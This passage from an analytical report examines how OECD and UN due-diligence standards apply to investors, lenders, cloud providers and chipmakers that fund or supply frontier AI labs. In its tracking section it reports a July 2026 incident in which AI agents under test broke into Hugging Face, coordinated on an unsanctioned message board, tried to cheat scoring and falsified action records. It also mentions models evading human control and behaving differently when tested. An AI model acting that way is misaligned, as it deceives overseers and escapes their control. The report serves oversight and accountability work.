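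The OECD acknowledges that a minority shareholder cannot direct a company and that bondholders have even less say over its daily decisions. Some countries' rules also make it hard for foreign shareholders to be heard. Investors can still write to a company, meet its managers, speak at its annual meeting, vote, or work with others.

The OECD gives two examples in which investor pressure seems to have worked. Soco, an oil company, committed to stop exploring in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after intensive pressure from its investors and mediation by the UK NCP. The other example is Mylan, whose product US prisons used in lethal injections. The Dutch NCP thought that talks with investors and the departure of some of them appeared to have improved the company's conduct. We can't tell what the pressure would have achieved in either case without the complaint. Both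 companies could also give up the disputed activity and keep the rest of their business, whereas a frontier lab asked by investors to hold back its next model may regard that model as its business.

### Index funds and shares held for clients

An index fund buys the shares in a published index, in the proportions set by the index provider. Its manager does not choose the companies and usually cannot drop one without departing from what it promised clients. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a human-rights organisation, brought a complaint that tested whether such a manager is linked to the companies in the index.

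The complaint concerned the Swiss bank UBS and Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance technology company. The Society said the authorities used Hikvision's technology against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. In 2019, a UBS index fund with an environmental and social label held 4,400 Hikvision shares, worth about $20,700, or 0.25% of the fund. UBS was also a custodian of Hikvision shares, meaning it held them for clients, sometimes in an account under its own name.

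UBS replied that it owned none of these shares, because the fund was a separate company that belonged to its investors and the other shares belonged to the bank's clients. UBS also argued that the Chinese state was responsible for the alleged abuses, and that such a broad reading of the Guidelines would give banks unmanageable responsibilities.

The Swiss NCP's *Initial Assessment* (2021) accepted the part of the complaint about the fund and rejected the part about custody. For the fund, it could not rule out a business relationship and a direct link. UBS sold the fund as its own product, so Hikvision somewhat resembled a supplier. UBS staff also held most of the board seats at the company managing the fund, which might give the bank some say over what the fund contained. As a custodian, however, UBS had a relationship only with its clients.

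By then the index provider, MSCI, had dropped Hikvision because of a US executive order, but the two sides still went into mediation. According to the Swiss NCP's *Final Statement* (2021), UBS agreed to take a leading role in raising the issue of human rights in index investing across the industry. They could not agree on exit clauses, which would have let the bank end a relationship that linked it to abuses. BankTrack's *Complaint proceedings against UBS discontinued* reports that the Society ended the talks because it thought UBS was unwilling to take responsibility for its index investments.

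BankTrack and OECD Watch took the custody question to OHCHR, which disagreed with the Swiss office. In advice dated 30 August 2021, the day of the last mediation meeting, OHCHR (2021) wrote that buying and holding shares creates a business relationship with the company even if the bank acts for a client who makes the decisions. As OECD Watch explains the reasoning, the bank's service consists of holding and trading the shares, so the service itself provides the link. If the standards exempted such services, banks would have a reason to arrange transactions to avoid scrutiny.

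OHCHR asks a custodian to assess its clients first, then the riskiest companies whose shares it holds. If the custodian finds a problem, it should first try to influence the clients, for example through contract terms, and approach the company only if that fails. The Swiss NCP, which has no appeal procedure, did not reopen the custody question. OHCHR's reading is better because the text covers services as well as investments. But the Swiss view has some merit, since a custodian neither chooses the shares nor advises anyone to buy them.

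A newer Swiss case left the position of index funds almost as unclear. Three NGOs complained about investments by UBS, Barclays and HSBC in CoreCivic and GEO Group, which run private prisons in the United States. All three banks refused mediation in August 2025, which Worth Rises' *European Banks Refuse OECD Offer of Mediation in Unprecedented Move* (2025) condemned as indifference to their responsibilities. UBS said that the due diligence required for index funds was unclear and that the OECD should write guidance, while the complainants said adequate guidance already existed. Citing the OECD's 2017 paper, the Swiss NCP's *Final Statement* (2025) recommended that UBS include index investments in its risk screening. It also recommended that UBS push for further clarification at the OECD.

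### Four holders of a lab's shares

Suppose our lab is listed on a stock exchange and its model has helped someone make the pathogen. The table applies the two questions to four kinds of shareholder or intermediary.

| Holder | Linked to the harm? | Main source of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund with 2% of the lab | Yes | Talks with the lab, votes, alliances with other investors |
| Investor in a technology company that owns part of the lab | Yes, in most cases | Pressure on the technology company to use its own influence |
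| Manager of an index fund that includes the lab | Probably | Talks with the lab and the index provider; offering a different index |
| Custodian bank | Yes for OHCHR, no for the Swiss NCP | Terms in its contracts with clients |

The pension fund might object that it bought its shares on the stock exchange, so its money went to the previous owner rather than the lab. This is a good reason to doubt that the fund contributed to the harm. But the fund is still linked to the harm, because linkage does not require an investor to have made a causal difference.

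The investor in the technology company is one step further away, but the standards set no limit on the number of steps. Gillard and colleagues give the example of a computer maker linked to abuses at a mine through several layers of suppliers. In an example from the OECD's 2017 paper, however, an investor in a joint venture is not linked to one partner's use of forced labour in an unrelated project, because the investor has no stake in that project. By the same logic, someone who owns shares only in the lab is not linked to abuses in the technology company's unrelated warehouses. A shareholder in the technology company is linked to those abuses and, through the company's stake, to the lab. If the company's stake in the lab were tiny, the shareholder could call the association extremely loose, though Nieuwenkamp's example of a loose association depended on separate production, not on size.

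An index manager has little choice about owning the lab, but it may have more influence than the pension fund, because its combined holding could exceed 2% if it runs many funds that track indices containing the lab. The OECD suggests that index investors screen their holdings regularly, discuss risks with the index provider and, in severe cases, consider moving to a tailored index. The custodian has the weakest connection of the four. Even on OHCHR's view, its first task would be to ask its clients what they are doing about the lab.

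### When a shareholder might contribute

The OECD thinks a minority shareholder in a listed company is unlikely to make a substantial contribution to harm. It could if it took a larger share and actively helped steer management in a way that led to the harm. For example, a hedge fund might buy 8% of the lab and campaign for it to move staff from safety testing to product development. If the lab gave in, and a model it would otherwise have tested properly then helped someone make the pathogen, the fund would have encouraged the harm much as a bank might by rewarding an early release. A small investor that only voted for the campaign would have a better defence, since its vote probably changed nothing.

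OHCHR told banks that prolonged inaction can turn a link to harm into a contribution to it. This argument is weaker for a small shareholder. A bank can refuse the next loan, but the lab may need nothing further from someone who bought its shares from another investor. If our pension fund ignored years of warnings about the lab's safeguards, it would fail to meet the standards, but it would probably still be only linked to the harm and so would not owe the victims remediation.

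### Is every saver responsible?

The standards apply to businesses, so an individual saver has no duties under them, even if the manager of the saver's index fund is linked to every company in the index. Being linked commits the institutions that manage the saver's money only to due diligence and the use of whatever influence they have, and it is not a finding of guilt. These limits partly answer the worry that anyone with a pension is linked to those companies too. UBS's complaint about unmanageable responsibilities is a version of that worry.

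The objection does show that we learn very little about a large investor from being told it is "linked" to harm. Any fund the size of NBIM, with its 7,000 companies, must have been linked to many harms. Responsible investors differ from irresponsible ones in the priorities they choose and what they do about them. The Norwegian NCP did not object to NBIM's work on children's rights, but it could not tell how the fund had decided to focus on them alone. An investor that left frontier labs off its list would face the same question about how it chose its priorities, and could not easily blame the size of its portfolio, because there are few such labs to check.

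## How are cloud providers and chipmakers involved in what AI labs do?

Investors are linked to the harm a lab causes because they own part of the lab, while any link to its cloud provider or chipmaker comes from what those companies sell it. The UN and OECD standards cover a company's customers as well as its suppliers, but in practice companies have done far more due diligence on their suppliers.

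NVIDIA designs many of the processors that frontier labs use. In its sustainability report for the year to January 2026, NVIDIA (2026) says that it reviewed independent audits of 93% of its most important suppliers over two years. Since 2016, all its master agreements with suppliers have required them to follow an industry code of conduct. An internal assessment identified "responsible product use" as one of the company's five main human-rights risks. But the report's section on product due diligence is only a few short paragraphs and doesn't give the number of customers NVIDIA has examined or turned away.

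This imbalance exists partly because a buyer can inspect a factory before placing an order and buy elsewhere if conditions are bad, while a seller often loses track of its product after the sale and loses revenue if it turns a customer away. Working conditions in a factory also tend to change slowly, whereas the owner of a processor can put it to a new use overnight. Legislators have also been warier of imposing duties concerning customers than suppliers, as a later section explains. But for a chipmaker, the catastrophic risks lie mostly with its customers and the people who use their models.

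### What suppliers should find out

The OECD AI guidance leaves mineral mining and hardware component manufacturing to other OECD guidance, so for a chipmaker it is mainly about customers. The OECD suggests that suppliers first identify which organizations they do business with are developing AI systems, and get an initial understanding of those systems. Relevant information includes who will use a system, for what purpose and in what political setting, and how someone might foreseeably misuse it.

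If this first look suggests a high risk, the supplier should approach the developer directly. It should ask:

- which standards on responsible AI the developer has committed to
- which serious risks it has found, and how it ranked them
- what it is doing about them, and by when
- how it tracks the results, and whether it has provided any remediation.

If the developer's answers don't give enough information, the supplier can consult academic studies, NGO reports or commercial safety ratings while it keeps pressing the developer for more.

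The cloud provider and the chipmaker would need to know whether the lab had tested its model's ability to help with pathogens, what it found and who checked the results. These questions are about the lab's own due diligence, so neither company has to test the model itself. The chipmaker sold its processors to the cloud provider, so it may have no direct contact with the lab. For companies that sell through others, the OECD recommends channels of communication along the whole sales chain.

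A lab may have good reason to refuse some of these requests. If its cloud provider also develops AI models, the lab would be giving details of an unreleased product to a competitor. The OECD accepts that commercial secrets and competition law limit what companies can share, and suggests non-disclosure agreements or disclosure to a trusted industry body. An independent evaluator could also tell the provider whether the lab's safeguards meet an agreed standard, without sharing the details.

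### When does a seller contribute to harm?

The surveillance system case described earlier is the guidance's only worked example of a seller contributing to what its customer does. The OECD cited both the customer's record and the design of the product, which could flag workers who often made negative remarks about the company.

The contrasting university example suggests that a seller can rely on what a customer says about its plans unless the seller has reason to doubt it. The developer would presumably still be directly linked to the university's secret monitoring because its product did the monitoring, although the OECD does not say so.

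The OECD also does not say whether a faulty design or a risky customer would be enough on its own. This matters for computing because a processor has no feature like the one that flagged complaints, which the developer of the surveillance system could have removed. If a supplier of computing contributes to harm, it will usually be because of what it knew, or should have known, about the customer.

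OHCHR's advice to banks suggests that this can be enough. Money is at least as general-purpose as computing, and a bank cannot redesign it to make it safer, yet on OHCHR's tests a bank that ignores a client's risks can still contribute to harm. It would be odd to hold a cloud provider to a lower standard than a bank, because the provider supplies the computing that the lab needs to build its model.

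### Chipmakers as control points

The OECD uses the term *control point* for a place in a value chain where a company has unusual visibility or leverage, or where a product is transformed. Control points are generally few, deal directly or indirectly with many other companies, and are, or soon will be, subject to regulation and audits. The OECD's examples are semiconductor manufacturers, foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies build products on) and very large online platforms. It does not list cloud providers, but the largest ones seem to fit the description.

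An investor that cannot examine every company in the chain can instead check whether the control points are doing their own due diligence. NVIDIA already does something similar with minerals. It relies partly on independent audits of smelters, which process metal before it reaches component makers, so it does not have to inspect every mine.

Other companies have reason to question a chipmaker because it is a control point, though this does not make it more responsible for harm or move it into a higher tier. If enough investors and customers asked NVIDIA how it assesses the labs that use its processors, the company would need a better answer than its current report provides.

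The idea also works less well for catastrophic AI risk. Checking control points is reassuring partly because the OECD expects them to face audits and regulation already. But the rules that most directly govern sales of advanced chips are export controls, which determine who may receive the chips and do not require permitted buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, so an investor would learn little about the risk of a pandemic from a chipmaker's perfect record on export controls.

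### What suppliers' policies say about customers

NVIDIA's *Human Rights Policy* (2022) said that the company expected customers to respect human rights when using its products. NVIDIA checked all customers against US government restrictions and commissioned outside research on potential customers it knew too little about. If it learned of a concern that a business partner was using its products in human-rights abuses, it would restrict or end the business until it had "high confidence" that this was not happening. It also said that it could not vet every future use of its processors or monitor them after sale. NVIDIA revised the policy in the year ending January 2026.

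NVIDIA's promise to restrict or end business is in one respect stricter than the UN Guiding Principles, which say a company should first weigh the harm that leaving may do. But the promise applies only after NVIDIA learns of a concern, and the policy's checks were mainly meant to prevent prohibited sales. NVIDIA (2024) similarly stressed in a published response that its products are general-purpose platforms and that customers must obey US law, including export controls, but legal compliance alone does not satisfy the UN Guiding Principles.

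Outsiders have questioned how thorough NVIDIA's checks are. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Nvidia Aug 2025* (2025) found no evidence that the company engaged with the people its business affects. A group of shareholders proposed an independent report on its customer due diligence, but later withdrew the proposal. According to PRI's *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, an entry in an investor network's database, they alleged that NVIDIA had sold chips to a cloud centre in Xinjiang that the Chinese government used to surveil Uyghurs. They also alleged that it had partnered with and invested in AnyVision, whose facial-recognition technology was used to surveil Palestinians.

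Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sets rules for customers in its terms of service. Its acceptable use policy (AWS, 2021) forbids customers to use its services, or let anyone else use them, to violate the rights of others or to encourage violence, terrorism or other serious harm. AWS may investigate suspected violations and disable access, and it may consider what the customer does to prevent prohibited activity when judging a case. Microsoft's and Google's cloud terms have long included similar bans on violating other people's rights.

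A separate policy covers Amazon's AI and machine-learning services. Customers who use these services for decisions that affect people's fundamental rights, health or safety must evaluate the risks and arrange human oversight. They must also tell AWS about their intended uses if it asks, which gives Amazon a contractual right to much of the information the OECD wants suppliers to gather. However, a lab that rents processors and runs its own software on them may not be using an "AI service" under this policy.

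Such terms give a cloud provider leverage, because it can point to a clause the customer accepted. But they allow the provider to investigate without committing it to do so. They also address misuse better than negligence. If a terrorist used our lab's model to make a pathogen, and the model ran on the provider's servers, the lab might well have broken the ban on letting others use the service for serious harm. If the lab had merely trained a dangerous model and neglected its safeguards, it would be hard to say which rule it had broken. To help prevent a catastrophe, the contract would need to require safety testing before the model's release.

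### Suppliers that are also investors and distributors

Several of the largest suppliers also invest in the labs and sell access to their models. A deal that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic announced in November 2025 combined all three roles. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, running on NVIDIA's systems. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and NVIDIA up to $10 billion. Microsoft would also offer Anthropic's Claude models to its cloud customers.

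Microsoft already had a similar relationship with OpenAI. Under terms announced in October 2025, it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By the end of 2024, Amazon had announced $8 billion of investments in Anthropic, and it too supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to Claude.

The OECD advises companies with several roles to adapt their due diligence to each, but does not say whether a combination of roles can change a company's tier. A company linked to a harm as both a supplier and a shareholder has not contributed to it merely because it has two links.

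But having several roles can change the facts that determine the tier. A large investor may learn things about a lab's safety problems that an ordinary supplier would not, which makes it harder to plead ignorance. It also has more ways to press for changes, so inaction is harder to excuse. And if the lab spends the investor's money on the investor's own computing services, the investor knows what the money is for, so it loses one of a financier's better defences, uncertainty about how a client will use the money (see the discussion of bank loans).

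Distribution makes the biggest difference. A cloud provider that offers a lab's model on its platform takes on part of the role of the OECD's Group 2, which includes companies that deploy and operate AI systems. It may decide who gets access, what the filters block and when to suspend an account. Suppose the terrorist had reached the model through the provider's platform, and the provider had neglected obvious checks on its customers. That failure would have helped make the harm possible, and the provider would probably have contributed to the harm even if it had done nothing wrong as a supplier and investor.

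### One computing contract, three sets of facts

Suppose a cloud provider rents our lab 50,000 processors for two years so the lab can train its next model and run it for users. The provider owns no shares in the lab and does not sell its models. After the release, someone uses the model to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The provider's tier depends on what happened before the misuse.

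In the first version there were no warning signs. Before signing, the provider asked the lab how it tested for help with biological weapons and got a credible answer, which an independent evaluator supported. The attacker then used a method nobody had foreseen. The provider is directly linked to the harm because the model ran on its service, but it did not contribute to the harm. It should now use its leverage to get the weakness fixed, but it does not owe the victims remediation. If it had never asked the lab, it could not rely on the absence of warnings, because help with biological weapons is a well-known enough risk that a provider should ask a frontier lab about it.

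In the second version, an outside evaluator reports halfway through the contract that users can easily get around the model's safeguards. The provider takes the report to the lab's board and refuses to supply more capacity until the lab fixes the problem and the model is retested. The lab strengthens the safeguards and passes the test, but the attacker later finds another way around them. The provider is probably still only linked to the harm. It knew about a serious risk, which counts against it, but its response reduced that risk. The case would be much harder if the lab had promised a fix and the provider had never checked whether it happened.

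In the third version, the provider receives the same report, does nothing about it, and rents the lab another 20,000 processors. The attacker then exploits the weakness that the evaluator described. The provider has probably contributed to the harm, because the harm was foreseeable, the provider had been told about the specific weakness, and it still expanded a service that the model needed to run. It should therefore help provide remediation in proportion to its share of responsibility. The provider could object that its product, unlike the surveillance system, was not designed for a harmful use. This objection is serious because the OECD's example relied on the product's design as well as the customer's record. But the provider knew more about the danger than the surveillance system's developer did, since it had evidence about the specific model it was running.

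The chipmaker's position is different even in the third version. It sold the processors before the report appeared and may have no practical way to take them back. It is probably only linked to the harm, unless it learned of the report and then supplied more processors for the same lab without asking questions. For products already sold, the OECD suggests that companies use leverage through continuing services, such as updates and customer support.

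### "Computing is general-purpose, and we can't see what customers do"

A supplier might reply that all three classifications are too demanding. Processors and data centres serve hospitals, film studios and weather forecasters as well as AI labs. A lab can't run without electricity either, but hardly anyone would say that its electricity company contributes to a pandemic. The supplier might add that it can't see inside a customer's training run, and that its other customers would be alarmed if it could.

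The argument that computing is general-purpose works better for a processor sold in a shop than for a contract to train one lab's next model, because the seller under such a contract knows who the customer is and roughly what it plans to build. Some hardware is also becoming less generic. Under the November 2025 deal, NVIDIA and Anthropic planned to adapt future NVIDIA designs to Anthropic's workloads. An electricity company is a harder case, because it may also know that its customer is a frontier lab. It too could probably be linked to the harm, though it would know less about AI and have less influence over how the lab develops its models. The OECD says that efforts to reduce risk should be proportionate to factors including a company's role, leverage and technical capabilities, which would justify asking much more of a cloud provider than of an electricity company.

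A cloud provider knows how many processors a customer is renting and for how long, but it may have no access to the customer's data or code. There is good reason to limit that access, since routine inspection would threaten the privacy of everyone who stores information in the cloud.

However, seeing inside the training run would tell the provider little about the risk of a pathogen. Someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the lab can share the results without giving the provider access to its systems. Providers can also learn a good deal from their own records. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Azure for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report in its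 business records, without looking at the customer's content.

A large cloud provider still cannot investigate every customer in this way, but like a large investor, it can start with the most serious risks. Only a few customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the provider already knows who they are because it bills them.

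## What would due diligence on catastrophic AI risk involve?

Once a bank or cloud provider knows that its customer is a frontier lab, it still has to decide what to ask, which answers to accept and what to write into the contract. Suppose our lab wants to borrow $4 billion from the bank and rent 50,000 processors from the cloud provider, mostly to train its next model. Neither company has the staff to test such a model itself.

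Financiers and suppliers already have some of what they need. OECD guidance provides six steps and a list of topics to raise with an AI developer. In practice, labs produce safety documents and outside evaluators write reports, though much of this practice dates only from 2026. Applying this material to a loan or a computing contract is extrapolation, because the OECD AI guidance has no worked example of a bank or cloud provider dealing with a catastrophic risk.

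### Identification

The bank starts with its list of borrowers, and the cloud provider with its billing records. The OECD advises companies to set thresholds in advance for a closer look, and to make a senior manager responsible for the process. As a simple threshold, the bank might examine every borrower that trains frontier models, and the provider every customer that rents more than a certain number of processors for training.

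This step should produce a short list of customers and, for each one, the ways its work could lead to a catastrophe. Our lab's entry would include a user getting the model's help with a pathogen, and the lab losing control of a model. The bank and the provider have to add loss of control themselves because the OECD's list of high-risk uses omits it.

Financiers and suppliers should also look beyond the products the lab sells, because a lab could lose control of a model long before releasing it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, gives two examples: a model might start running inside the company without authorisation, or try to corrupt its successor.

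### Risks that are unlikely but very severe

The bank's risk officers may think a catastrophe is too improbable to spend time on. The OECD's test includes likelihood as well as severity, but has no formula for combining them. If we multiplied the two, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people would count the same as the certain death of 50,000. But nobody has a reliable probability to use in that calculation.

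The OECD's rule on unlikely but very severe risks avoids the problem by focusing on what the developer does. The developer can respond first to whichever risk it considers most significant, but it should show that "both risks are being considered and monitored".

The lab may therefore decide to work first on a common problem, such as bad medical advice, but it can't stop monitoring the risk of a pathogen. The OECD wrote this rule for developers, but it gives the bank and the provider a question they can ask without taking sides on how likely a catastrophe is: what is the lab monitoring, and what result would make it act? A lab that replies only that the risk is tiny has not answered. (Whether ranking by severity makes sense for a risk that everyone bears is a question for a later section.)

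### Assessment: what to ask the lab

The table turns the OECD's general list of information to request from a developer into questions for a frontier lab. The questions and suggested evidence are extrapolations.

| OECD topic | Question for the lab | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to standards | Which safety framework applies to the next model, and does it apply before release? | The framework, with any exceptions the lab has made |
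| Serious risks found | What have tests shown about help with pathogens and about evading human control? | Results, methods and the names of outside testers |
| Criteria for ranking risks | What result would make the lab delay training or release? | A threshold the lab set before it ran the tests |
| Prevention and mitigation | Which safeguards already work, and which are still plans? | Completion dates and a responsible executive |
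| Tracking | How would the lab find out that a safeguard had failed? | Records of past failures and near misses |
| Remediation | What has the lab done for people its earlier incidents harmed? | Payments, repairs and changes to its systems |

Each company should also ask about its own role. The bank needs to know how much of the loan will pay for training, and whether the repayment schedule depends on releasing the model by a certain date. The provider needs to know which of the lab's systems will run on its servers, how the lab isolates them from the internet, and who can stop a training run outside working hours.

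Each company should finish this step with a written assessment that separates what the lab demonstrated from what it merely asserted, and records what it refused to disclose. If the lab's answers are too thin, the bank can use the same substitutes that the OECD suggests to suppliers, such as academic studies and safety ratings. (The next section considers what to do if the lab keeps refusing.)

### What evidence was available in late 2026?

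A lab's *safety framework* sets out which dangers the lab tests for and how it will respond to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the models that fall under California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. The bank can hold a lab to the promises in its framework, but it needs other evidence to check whether the lab keeps them.

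A *system card* is a report that a lab publishes about a model and the tests it has undergone. Some cards include outsiders' findings. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its contributions to these cards, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. But as Apollo points out, testing the finished model comes too late to catch problems during development. It also reveals little about the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

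Reports about whole companies suit a lender better, because it lends to a company. One example is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at intervals, independently of product releases, so a bank could consult each new edition before lending more. However, the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

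METR also reviews labs' safety arguments. METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. It published its original review and an updated one, which anticipated revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A bank with no technical staff could compare the versions and see whether the lab had changed its argument in response to criticism.

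*Embedded evaluators* work inside a lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions.

The result of an independent assessment can be hard for a lender to use. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR was at least allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not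 discuss, so a lender would know what it was taking on trust.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. They will look at whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.

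*Safety ratings* compare labs. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has based its ratings partly on a questionnaire in which labs report, among other things, which outside organisations tested a model before release and for which dangers. OpenAI answered in 2025 that US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. Such answers help a bank see quickly which labs do less than their competitors. But they come from the labs themselves, and a rating based on an old model may be a poor guide to the next one, so ratings are better for choosing which labs to investigate than for approving a loan.

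### Mitigation: what to put in the contract

The OECD advises companies to write their expectations into contracts and to link incentives, such as future orders, to a business partner's conduct. It also recommends *corrective action plans*, which set out how and by when the partner will fix a problem, and how both sides will measure progress. The guidance does not include model clauses on catastrophic risk, but the table lists some suggested clauses.

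| Term | In the bank's loan | In the cloud contract | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | The lab reports serious safety failures within three days | The same, but at once if the provider's systems may be at risk | Extrapolation |
| Evaluator access | An independent evaluator examines the model before and during training | The same evaluator can also check how the lab isolates its systems | Existing voluntary practice; a contractual duty is extrapolation |
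| Funding in stages | The bank lends $1 billion at a time, after a satisfactory safety report | Does not apply | Common in lending; the safety condition is extrapolation |
| Conditions on further computing | Does not apply | The provider adds processors only after the lab fixes known serious weaknesses | Application of OECD advice on future orders |
| Corrective action plan | Missed deadlines delay the next payment | Missed deadlines delay the next expansion | OECD guidance; the penalties are extrapolation |

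The clause on incidents should cover training and internal testing as well as released products. It should also define an incident by what the model or its users managed to do, such as bypassing the lab's restrictions, whether or not anyone was harmed. Otherwise the lab could choose not to disclose a near miss.

The bank could model its terms for evaluator access on existing agreements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce will say publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce will document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator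 Forum, which a lender could also refer to instead of inventing its own.

The bank would want to change two of Transluce's terms. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions to the other results. A loan agreement could require the lab to show the bank the full findings in confidence, including those on internal models. The evaluator could withhold any instructions that would help someone make a weapon and still tell the bank how serious the weakness was.

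Badly designed terms could make the lab less safe. If every incident automatically stopped the next payment, the lab would have a strong reason not to look for incidents or report them. The contract should therefore penalise concealment and missed repairs more heavily than an incident the lab reports promptly. The cloud provider also needs to be careful about what it withholds, because refusing extra processors for training would slow the lab down, but cutting off the servers that run its safety monitoring could increase the danger.

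### Tracking: the break-in at Hugging Face

The OECD recommends that companies periodically check whether their business partners are carrying out the measures they promised and whether those measures work. An incident in July 2026 shows what such checks could involve. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

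METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack that seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

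The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it was a loss of control, and a lender relying on the usual documents would have had no warning of it. Apollo's page dates the GPT-5.6 Sol system card to 9 July, the day after the message board started. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol. The main model involved was internal.

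METR's report would have answered some of a lender's questions. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But the agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour related to the attack. As Greenblatt notes, they did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Those subjects matter most to someone deciding whether to lend OpenAI more money or supply it with more computing power.

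METR has itself proposed questions for a fuller investigation of such incidents. As The Decoder reports them, they include which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. A bank or cloud provider could have adapted these after the break-in and asked OpenAI:

- When did you first learn that agents were using unsanctioned message boards? (OpenAI has said that this had been happening in training since May.)
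- Why did your safeguards fail to stop them?
- What in the agents' training encouraged this behaviour, and have you changed it?
- How far did the agents get into your own systems, and when did you regain control?
- Who outside the company will check that your fixes work?

A cloud provider should also have asked whether any of the agents had run on its servers and could have reached other customers' data. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a lender would need the right to delay its next payment in the meantime.

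The next step would have been to follow up on the fixes. In August OpenAI announced stricter controls on its internal work. Under one of them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI will halt a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. A bank could ask every quarter how many alerts OpenAI had received, how many processes it had halted, and how often it had missed the deadline.

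Those figures would show whether staff were following the rule, but not whether dangerous behaviour had occurred without triggering an alert. Evaluators can test for this by trying to get bad behaviour past the monitoring system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI had recently done such an exercise with METR and had preliminarily agreed to another. The bank should give more weight to the results of these exercises than to a statement that OpenAI had installed new monitoring.

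At the end of each review, the bank and the provider should decide whether to continue as planned, attach new conditions or withhold further money and computing power. They should record their reasons, because a critic may later ask what they knew when they went ahead.

### Communication

The OECD wants companies to publish how they choose which risks to address, what they have found and what they are doing about it, with due regard for confidentiality and security. Neither the bank nor the provider could publish the lab's test results on pathogens, but the bank could report how many frontier labs it had assessed, which safety terms it normally required, and how many loans it had changed or refused over safety concerns. The provider could publish the same information about its largest computing contracts, which would be more informative than NVIDIA's report, which gives no figures on customers.

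Both companies could also adopt METR's practice of saying when confidentiality has kept important evidence out of a report. Readers could then tell a bank that found no serious problem from one that found a problem it couldn't discuss. The bank may need the lab's consent to publish even this, so it should get that consent in the loan agreement, while the lab still needs the money.

### Remediation

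If the bank or the provider is only linked to a harm, it owes no remediation itself, but the OECD expects it to use its leverage to get the lab to provide some. Remediation can be relevant to the kind of failure that might one day lead to a catastrophe, because smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, leave victims who can make a claim. After that break-in, a lender could have asked whether OpenAI had compensated those affected and helped to repair the damage.

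Guaranteeing that the harm will not recur may involve shutting down the system responsible. To prepare for a claim, the bank could require the lab to carry insurance or set money aside, and the provider could agree to preserve records that victims might need as evidence. These measures are extrapolations, and no reserve would be large enough to cover the harm from a pandemic. A later section considers what remediation can mean for harm on that scale.

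### Can a bank judge this evidence?

A lender might object that it lacks the expertise for this, and even specialists struggle with the evidence. METR's investigators had so much material on the July attack that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they described those agents as often unreliable. In the Anthropic assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A loan officer who has not seen that evidence can hardly be confident about what it shows.

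However, the bank does not have to work out for itself how dangerous the model is. It can check whether the lab commissioned outside tests, whether the evaluators got the access they requested, and whether the lab met its deadlines for repairs. It can hire an adviser for the technical questions, as the underwriter in the Thun Group's mining case did when it sent a consultant to the site. Banks that share a loan could split the cost.

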